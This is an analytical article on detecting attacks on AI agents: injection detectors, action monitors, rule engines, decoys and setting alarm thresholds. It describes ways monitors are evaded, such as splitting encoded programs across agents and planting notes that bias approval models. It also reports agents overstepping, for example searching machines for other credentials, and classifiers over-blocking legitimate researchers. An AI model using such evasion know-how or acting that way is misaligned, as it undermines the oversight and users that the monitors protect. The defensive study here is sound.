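Detection rates carried over much less well. PIGuard caught the most injections on BIPIA and almost none on AgentDojo, which is explained by the 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in its published training data. The data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs that carried those instructions and 56% of the outputs that carried the nine missing from its training data. It had apparently learned how a certain kind of document looks when it contains an attack, and training on the attack's wording didn't help elsewhere. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent test sets. Its developers had trained it on other tool outputs with planted instructions, but not on either test set.

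Even the good figures are upper bounds, because the attacks came from fixed public collections, and an attacker who tunes the text against a particular detector would evade it more often. Every detector except PIGuard also missed most of the BIPIA injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task.

A false alarm rate of 1% per output is also high for long jobs. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless outputs has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. One remedy is to make flags less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans the files, web pages and command results that the company's coding agent reads. When the detector flags something, the system still passes the text to the agent, but adds a warning that the text is suspect and that the agent should keep to what the user asked. A false alarm then does very little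 harm, but a correct flag helps only if the agent heeds the warning.

### Judging what the agent does

Auto mode therefore also includes an action monitor, a detector that judges a proposed tool call before it runs. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such calls, but in auto mode the monitor, a second Claude model, approves them instead. It checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not file reads and edits inside the project.

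The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and tool outputs so that instructions planted in them don't reach it. If a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the monitor doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command to send the passwords, which nothing in the user's messages justifies. The drawback is that the monitor sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, for example, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

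The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons at length only about the calls that this check would block. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the longer one reduced that to 0.4%. But the longer check also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

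When the monitor blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person. The monitor also checks any task the agent hands to a second agent. Without that check, the second agent's monitor would treat the instruction as the user's own, and everything that followed from it would look authorised.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares it with the human approval it replaced. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Human approval is a weak standard for comparison, because real users approve 97%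 of permission requests and the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Still, people working on their own projects would presumably take more care than paid testers in a practice environment. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode's monitor. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

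Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the detectors, because attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, which left the detectors almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's figures in the same test are more informative about monitoring. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. Blocking every attack in a fixed set also doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail. Later that month, a researcher named Rehberger published an attack from outside the set that worked on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a small number of attempts, according to *Claude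 Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Other monitors also have difficulty judging consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is in force and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A monitor that has only learned that refunds are risky gets half of the cases wrong. Two of eight monitors, one built on Qwen3.5-27B and one on OpenAI's open Safeguard model, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

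The monitors differed more on 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one, letting a user open a folder because he owned one document inside it. Safeguard refused 174 of 767 legitimate requests.

Jing and colleagues also found that many apparent successes were malfunctions. When they asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured written review, it returned no usable decision in about three quarters of cases. The system blocks an action when it gets no decision, so this monitor looked excellent when judged only by the harms it prevented. In one run it allowed no forbidden actions, but it also allowed only 10 of the 80 legitimate ones. Forcing the output into the right format raised the number of legitimate actions allowed to 71, and the monitor still allowed no forbidden ones.

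### Rule engines

Whether a tool call is harmful depends largely on its arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the account number on a payment. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking the arguments in the same recordings lowered the rate to 1.2%.

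When the correct arguments for a tool call are on record, ordinary software can check them. For example, a rule engine for payments compares the payee, account, amount and reference with the company's own vendor record and approves the payment only if they match. Because the engine doesn't interpret prose, persuasive text can't influence it, and an attacker can fool it only by forging the record.

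*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested language models that checked payments proposed by an agent. Each payment came with a free-text justification, and the models checked it against an invoice, a vendor record or a supplier's web portal. Notes in the justification, such as a false warning that the vendor was under investigation, made the weaker models refuse correct payments. Ministral 3 refused 87% of the payments that carried such notes and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 45%, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon refused none. An attacker can therefore use such notes to block a company's payments even if they can't use them to steal money.

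In a larger run with twelve small models, one note led ten of them to vote against correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have gotten a fraudulent payment the same two approvals, because monitors that read the same document tend to fail together. No rule for counting these twelve votes could therefore have distinguished the two cases. Adding a rule engine that read the vendor record solved this, because the correct payments now had approvals based on two separate records.

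A rule engine checks only consistency, so it will approve a payment request from a criminal who has taken over an employee's account if every field is in order. The engine also needs a record to compare against, and no database lists which branches a user meant by "old".

Fixed rules can also close off whole routes, though only those that someone thought to list. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, put a gate that uses no model between coding agents and a mock service. The agents attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every one. When the agents had neither the gate nor any security rules to read, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The study was also meant to test whether a page of written rules would hold the agents back, but a scripting error left the gate on in the runs that would have shown this.

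### Harm that no single step contains

All of these detectors check one document or action at a time. In many agent systems, one model plans a job, others fetch or write parts of it, and a final one assembles the parts and runs the result. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks that split a harmful program across several agents' messages so that each message looks ordinary.

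They prove a limit on any monitor that judges one message at a time. Let P_att(o) be the probability that a message in an attack is o, and P_ben(o) the probability of the same message in harmless traffic. If the monitor flags o with probability φ(o), then

detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ φ(o) · [P_att(o) − P_ben(o)]

The monitor can do no better than to flag exactly those messages that are more common in attacks, which makes every term in the sum positive or zero. The sum is then the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so

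detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

If the distance is 0.02, a monitor that flags 5% of harmless messages can flag at most 7% of the messages in an attack. A larger model or more training can't raise that limit, because the message doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

The experiments came close to this worst case. Hu and Wang split each attack into three parts and set every monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms. They then ran 50 attacks on a system built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B:

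| What the monitor received | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each step separately | 0 |
| All the parts, still encoded | 0 |
| All the parts, after trying common decoders | 0 |
| A language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
| The full record, with a trained injection detector | 10 |
| The assembled and decoded program | 50 |

Splitting alone didn't defeat the step-by-step monitors. A trained injection detector still worked fairly well when the parts contained suspicious traces, and dropped to chance level only when each part looked like normal traffic. Even a monitor that was given every part needed the program in a form it could read.

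The last row is an upper bound on what a deployed monitor could detect, because Hu and Wang told the monitor in that row which family of encodings the attacker had used. A monitor without this help, trained only on harmless traffic, could often pick out the assembled attacks by their code-like structure. But when the harmless traffic included real programming work, it ranked the real code as more suspicious than the attacks. The study covers only hidden programs, and the same monitor did worse than chance on a harmful instruction in plain language.

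A practical lesson is to check the parts when they are combined into something that can run. For example, Anthropic's action monitor is instructed to judge the contents of a script that the agent writes and then runs, not just the short command that starts it. If an attacker divides a project among several accounts, the parts are not combined within any one session.

### Decoys

A decoy can detect misuse without having to recognise harm. The defender plants something that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and waits for someone to use it. Security teams used decoys long before AI agents existed. A honeypot is a fake machine or service, and a honeytoken is a piece of fake data. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with setting out four kinds of honeytoken: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later proposed honeywords, which are false passwords stored among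 the real ones. A thief who cracks the password file can't tell which are false, and logging in with one raises an alarm.

Defenders of agent systems put fake credentials in configuration files and backups, where real ones would be. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) does this in a test environment. Each fake credential ends in six random characters, with about 2.2 billion possible endings, so testers can tell which task a credential in an agent's output came from. Searching for the exact string is simple but misses credentials that the agent has encoded or paraphrased. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) therefore combines fake credentials with a monitor of the model's activations and a running estimate of how much has leaked over the conversation.

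Fake tools are the newer kind of decoy. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server tells an agent what it offers. *Anatomy of a tripwire*, from Decoy, a company that sells this defence, describes adding tools that appear to export private keys or create an administrator account. Each installation gets six of these by default from a pool of more than forty. The selection depends on the customer's token, so a call to one helps identify the installation. Thinkst (2026), the company behind a widely used honeytoken service, offers a whole fake MCP server. It suggests that customers who already use MCP list the server without enabling it and set it to alert only when something calls a tool, because any agent that reads the configuration file may connect to the server.

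An honest agent should rarely touch a decoy because its work doesn't call for it. For example, an agent fixing a bug has no need to export a private key, but it may well try to if it is following an attacker's instructions.

### Whether attackers take the bait

The main test on AI attackers suggests that placement decides whether a decoy works. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small records service with a real flaw (a debugging page that leaked a working key) and scattered decoys around it. A language model agent found the key and exported the records in six requests. It never touched a decoy, because it already had what it needed.

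Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the spot where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with another model:

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only closing the leak prevented thefts. The fake key stopped no further thefts, but it let the defender identify the attacker, which a missing page can't do. The models were small, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and in the 60 sessions Ghifiardi had told the agent which pages to look at. A stronger attacker that explores on its own might find more decoys or avoid more of them.

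Other researchers have built honeypots to reveal AI attackers. The first, from late 2024, contained hidden instructions that would make an attacking agent reveal itself or spoil its own work. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) observes that developers now train models to resist such instructions, which weakens the method. It also reports that one attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed telltale signs, and 19% of the time when it did not. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. The paper's own design sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the service, where even a working attack does no damage.

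### The claim of zero false positives

Decoy says its fake tools produce no false positives and calls this "a mathematical property of the setup". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, similarly calls any contact with a honeypot "definitionally adversarial". Its detector assigns a confidence of 1.0 when an agent calls a fake tool.

The argument assumes that an agent does only what its task requires, but honest agents often do more. Ghifiardi recorded one that had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page anyway, chose the fake key it found there, and lost its access. In another run, an honest agent read the fake key but did not use it.

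Dhuri's experiment suggests the same. Dhuri left a powerful access token beside an expired credential in some of the projects. One coding agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used the token in all five runs without a rules file. In five runs with the file, it never sent that token, but it once tried an administrator's token from a backup file. If these tokens had been decoys, each use would have set off an alarm with no attacker present.

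Reports from everyday use are similar. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent got a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Sophos, a security company, finds that coding agents set off rules written to catch human intruders, because when a command fails, the agents try alternatives until something works. Elastic, another security company, describes a coding agent that tried to extract decrypted passwords from a computer's keychain before other security software stopped it.

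None of these cases gives a false-alarm rate. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, by a network security engineer, describes the rate for traditional honeypots as "near zero", which is easier to defend than zero. The rate probably depends on the decoy. An agent correcting a spelling mistake has little reason to use a tool that unseals a company's password vault, so false alarms may well be very rare there. A usable key in a configuration file is much more tempting to an agent that has just failed to log in. Ghifiardi's results suggest that decoys catch attackers when the decoys lie on the path to something useful. Honest agents in difficulty take the same path, so more tempting decoys will tend to catch more of them as well as more attackers.

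The stronger claim also matters when developers use decoys to train other detectors. *AgentShield* (2026) combines fake tools, planted credentials and a list of permitted argument values. It uses the alarms these raise as training labels, and describes the labels as free of false positives. If some of the alarms come from curious agents, a classifier trained on them will learn to treat curiosity as an attack.

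A triggered decoy proves that something used an item it had no need for, and often shows where, but not that an attacker was involved. Investigators need the record of what led up to the call to tell a hijacked agent from an overeager one, which is why OWASP recommends logging each tool call with its arguments, the identity behind it and whether a person approved it. A planted instruction shortly before the trigger suggests a hijacking, while a string of failed logins suggests an overeager agent.

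Stopping the agent is sensible in either case, because no agent should be using stray credentials, but banning the customer is not. Ghifiardi calls a trigger "high-signal but not conclusive" and recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. In the experiments, a client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes while the other clients kept working. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker's login to a honeypot led the system to refuse the attacker's next request for records within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate client on the same service then completed all 100 of its requests.

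## Setting thresholds when attacks are rare

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator has to decide how high it must be to trigger action. When perhaps one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, that decision affects honest users far more often than attackers.

### The threshold curve

A hypothetical detector's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and another centred on 4 for attacks, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap a little, so no threshold perfectly separates attacks from harmless exchanges.

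| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50.0% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives a straight line between those corners, and a good detector's curve rises steeply above it. Changing the threshold only moves the operator to another point on the same curve, so improving the curve itself requires a better detector.

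Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC). This is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC is a poor guide when attacks are rare, because most of the area lies at false alarm rates that no operator would accept. When Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on short security requests, it had a higher AUROC than the text monitor Kimi K3 (0.962 against 0.948), but Kimi K3 did better on the part of the curve below 10% false alarms. Moving the probe to a stricter threshold cut its false alarm rate on those requests from 5.7% to 2.0%, but also cut its detection rate from 79% to 68%.

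In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule gives the best possible curve. For each item x, it uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that item is among attacks than among harmless traffic:

Λ(x) = p(x | attack) / p(x | harmless)

The operator chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α, and flags x when

Λ(x) > k, where k is set so that P(Λ(x) > k | harmless) = α

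No other rule with a false alarm rate of α or less detects more attacks. A rule that flags different items at the same false alarm rate replaces items whose ratio is above k with items whose ratio is k or less, so it loses at least as many detections as it gains.

In the invented example, the likelihood ratio of attacks to harmless traffic rises with the score, from 1 at a score of 2 to about 55 at a score of 3, so a threshold on the score is already the best rule. Real operators don't know the score distributions for harmless traffic and attacks. They have plenty of harmless traffic to estimate the first, but they depend largely on red-teaming to estimate the second, and attackers can change it by changing what they send.

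### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges.

- True flags: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False flags: 99,999,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 50,000
- Precision: 900 / 50,900 ≈ 1.8%

About 55 of every 56 flags are mistakes. Catching every attack would raise precision only to about 2%. To make half of the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.0009%, or nine exchanges in a million.

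*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

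Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion changes little with different inputs unless attacks become common. Axelsson remarked that if 30% of a network's activity were hostile, it would have more serious problems than false alarms. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined office.

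Axelsson worried about how even a hundred false alarms a day would affect the security staff who read them. No one had studied this for intrusion detection, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. Staff who distrust an alarm dismiss some true warnings along with the false ones, so the system's detection rate overstates how many attacks they stop.

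Tests of AI detectors often hide the problem by including far too many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated how their own detectors would perform if 2% of agent sessions were hijacked. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each hijacking it caught. If one session in a thousand were hijacked, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

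*StepShield* (2026) studies monitors for rogue agents. Its best monitor catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour and flags 5.6% of harmless cases. About 60% of its alerts are correct on the test set, where 8.1% of cases are rogue, a rate the study calls realistic. If one case in a thousand were rogue, about 1.7% of its alerts would be correct.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A threshold can have low precision and still be right. Airport scanners flag many harmless bags for each weapon they find, but few people would want them switched off. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack.

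Let π be the base rate, C_miss the cost of missing an attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Flagging an item is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of flagging it:

C_miss · P(attack | x) > C_false · P(harmless | x)

By Bayes' theorem, the two probabilities are in the proportion π · p(x | attack) to (1 − π) · p(x | harmless). Substituting these and rearranging gives a cut-off for the likelihood ratio:

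Λ(x) > [C_false · (1 − π)] / [C_miss · π]

If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is an attack and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an item should be flagged when it is at least about ten times (99,999 / 10,000) as likely to turn up among attacks as among harmless exchanges. An item exactly at this cut-off has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack.

For the invented detector, a ratio of 10 corresponds to a threshold of about 2.6, which catches 92% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges. Compared with a threshold of 3, it catches about 82 more attacks per 100 million exchanges and adds about 365,000 false alarms. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, missing the extra attacks would have cost 820,000 units, so the lower threshold is better despite the added false alarms.

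The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Nobody can say with confidence that missing a request for help with a pathogen is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a biology student, and a tenfold change in that judgement moves the cut-off tenfold. The rule also treats all false alarms as equally harmful, although the thousandth in a reviewer's queue may do more harm than the first because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Many developers therefore set a false alarm rate they think users will tolerate and catch as many attacks as they can at that rate, which is the approach Neyman and Pearson described.

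Claude Fable 5 launched with very broad biology classifiers, which reflect how heavily Anthropic weighed missed misuse. Anthropic accepted the false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. For cybersecurity, it set a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch.

A missed attack can also do more damage to the company than the attacker does to anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same demonstration, so the bypass gave an attacker little new. But the US government had responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model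 for all users for almost three weeks. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. That trade is easier to understand if another miss could lead to another suspension than if the only benefit is the harm prevented.

The base rate in the formula can differ between groups of users, which is a good argument for verification. If checking people's identity and employer makes attackers ten times rarer among approved users, the cut-off rises from 10 to about 100, assuming misses and false alarms do the same harm as before. Honest specialists then get fewer false alarms without any change to the detector. The gain is smaller if approved accounts can do more damage, because the cut-off falls as misses become more harmful.

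### Calibration and drift

To achieve a chosen false alarm rate, an operator calibrates the detector on harmless traffic that was not used to train it. The operator scores a sample of this traffic, sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that the detector flags the desired share. With 10,000 harmless conversations and a target of 0.1%, for example, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

Only ten conversations then determine the threshold, so chance affects it heavily. The true false alarm rate could easily be between about 0.05% and 0.17%. A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is low either. Alfano and colleagues tested three text monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At the strictest setting the monitors flagged none of them, but the 95% interval still extends to 0.12% of sessions. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need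 about 300,000 harmless items without a single flag.

Whole-number scores also make it hard to set a threshold precisely. A language model asked to rate harm from 0 to 100 gives many items the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point can flag many more items at once and overshoot the target.

Operators who use live traffic as their harmless sample may set the threshold too high, because some of that traffic is attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million exchanges contain about ten attacks. These hardly affect a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, which allows 1,000 flags. But at a target of 0.001%, which allows ten flags, the attacks could account for most of the highest scores and raise the threshold so far that the detector misses similar attacks.

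#### Many chances to be wrong

Calibration also has to match the way the detector runs. A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each token has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token reply has a 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the rate per reply at 0.05%, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 2 million.

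Neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so the errors aren't independent and this calculation overstates the problem. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each harmless session is more accurate, because it accounts for both the length of sessions and the similarity of neighbouring scores. Alfano and colleagues did something close to this. They first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses, then moved both together until the detector flagged no more than the target share of harmless sessions. They counted whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Averaging scores over several tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, also helps.

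#### When the traffic changes

How well a threshold works depends on how closely the calibration sample matches live use. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and on Anthropic's live traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Both refused a smaller share of live queries than of public chats, which is more convenient than refusing a larger share, but their live rates differed by about a factor of two despite the same calibration.

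The change can be much larger when agents start using new tools. Abbasi and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and hid the tool names to simulate tools that were new to the detectors. The false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for a simple statistical model, and from 4.5% to 74% for a small recurrent network that processes the sequence of tool calls. The network's training data had included no unknown tools, so its response to one was essentially arbitrary. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the network's false alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

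That remedy deals with unfamiliar tool names but not with every change of subject. Another detector reads a text description of each step and has no special input for unknown tools. When Abbasi and colleagues left one subject area out of its training and tested it on that area, its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, for web tasks. For banking tasks, its detection rate instead fell to 35%. An operator watching only for a rise in flags would notice the first failure but could mistake the second for a period with few attacks.

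Operators can reset the threshold to restore the old number of flags without using labels. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new area. The statistical model's false alarm rate fell, but only to between 22% and 31%, and the recurrent network then caught just 12% to 27% of attacks. A detector that no longer distinguishes attacks from harmless work can still produce the expected number of flags, so operators need a fresh labelled sample, including known attacks, to check the rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

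An update to the detector can cause the same kind of failure even when the traffic doesn't change. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a July 2026 release of OpenAI's Codex coding tool changed the instructions for its safety monitor. The monitor then mistook ordinary uploads of code to developers' own private repositories for data theft. OpenAI withdrew the change within four days.

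### Why published rates don't compare

False alarm rates from different studies often look comparable because they are all percentages. The figures below come from different units and different kinds of traffic:

| Detector | Unit | Traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | Query | All live traffic | 0.038% |
| Fable 5's safeguards at launch | Session | All live traffic | Under 5% |
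| Reflection's probe, 5% setting | Session | Harmless coding | 0.56% |
| Reflection's probe, 5% setting | Session | Harmless sessions in its own test set | 5.44% |
| Reflection's probe, 5% setting | Request | Harmless security questions | 5.73% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Session | Harmless AgentDojo runs | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Session | Harmless AgentDrift runs | 31.3% |

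The two rates for all live traffic include correct flags as well as false ones, and they use different units. A session usually contains many queries, so a company that reports the share of sessions flagged could publish a much higher rate than one that reports the share of queries flagged, even with the same detector.

The kind of harmless traffic matters just as much. Reflection's probe used the same settings in all three rows, yet its false alarm rate was about ten times as high on security questions as on ordinary coding. AlignmentCheck is a published set of instructions that has a language model judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. Its false alarm rate differed by a factor of eight between two collections of agent sessions, partly because one of them, AgentDrift, includes harmless examples that are easy to mistake for attacks (hard negatives).

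Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the mixture of ordinary harmless sessions and hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble attacks, affects precision. Their statistical model flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. A developer can therefore triple a detector's reported precision by choosing easier harmless examples. The mixture used in testing should match the one expected in deployment, and reports that give a rate for all users should also give one for the groups whose work resembles an attack.

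Axelsson noticed a related fault in a large US military-sponsored test of intrusion detectors. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarm rates hardly changed. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless activity.

### Stronger responses need stronger evidence

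A second check by another model may cost an honest user a fraction of a second, while a ban can cost them their work. The cost rule therefore gives a different cut-off for each response. The cost ratios below are invented, with attacks again at 1 in 100,000:

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of an attack at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
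| Refusal | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ban | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 11 |

An item with a ratio of 0.1 is ten times more typical of harmless traffic than of attacks. Checking it again can still make sense if the check takes very few resources and a miss would be disastrous. A ban needs evidence 100,000 times as strong. One score can rarely provide that, so the operator has to look for more evidence.

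*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar argument about networks in which few users are hackers. Most signals are false, so acting on every one wastes effort, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The study proposes policies that wait before responding. Waiting is safer for honest users but gives a real attacker more time, so it works best when the operator can limit the damage in the meantime with a refusal or a restriction that is easy to lift.

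### The cost to honest users

False alarms fall unevenly on users, and people who do legitimate work on dangerous subjects are the most likely to get many of them. If the 50,000 false flags in the worked example all went to 1,000 such specialists, each would get an average of 50, and other users would never see a false alarm.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude was blocking security researchers in the middle of their work. Once the classifier had flagged something in a conversation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to restart the session. Anthropic offered a form for requesting an exemption and has since introduced levels of access for verified security workers, but it warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked. Vaughan describes similar complaints about Codex between May and July from security professionals, engineers who keep services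 running and game designers, some of whom found their responses hidden or their accounts flagged. These reports show how the errors affect users, but they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because users who have no trouble seldom write about it.

Users who know about a block can at least work around it. When Fable 5 launched, some safeguards on AI research were invisible to the people they affected. After researchers criticised this, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it, but honest researchers then can't tell a false alarm from a weak model, so they can't report the false alarm.

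Anthropic's classifiers still restricted biologists after the company narrowed them in August. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

Human investigators can't always determine whether a user means harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic blocked accounts used for research on topics such as bird flu and venom toxins. The company said the people in its case studies were working scientists and that it couldn't be certain whether they meant harm. It also said they had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. That conduct is better grounds for a block than the research topic,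 but a scientist in an unsupported country might do the same just to get access.

#### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Bans can follow breaches of any of its terms, including the rules on supported regions, so the total is a poor measure of how many attackers it caught. Even if only 1% of the bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 114,000 accounts.

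The published appeal figures are not enough to calculate the true error rate. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024, an appeal success rate of about 4%. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, cites Anthropic figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes for the second half of 2025, a rate of about 3%.

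Dividing successful appeals by all bans gives about 0.1% in either period, but that would be the share of wrongful bans only if every wrongly banned user appealed and every appeal was decided correctly. Someone running thousands of spam accounts has little reason to appeal, as does an honest user who can open an account with a competitor. A company could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

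*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failed appeal on social media. Camille Hanson taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It says its older tools made the five bans reporters asked about. We can't tell how many people Meta still bans by mistake without knowing the number of decisions and its staff's error rate.

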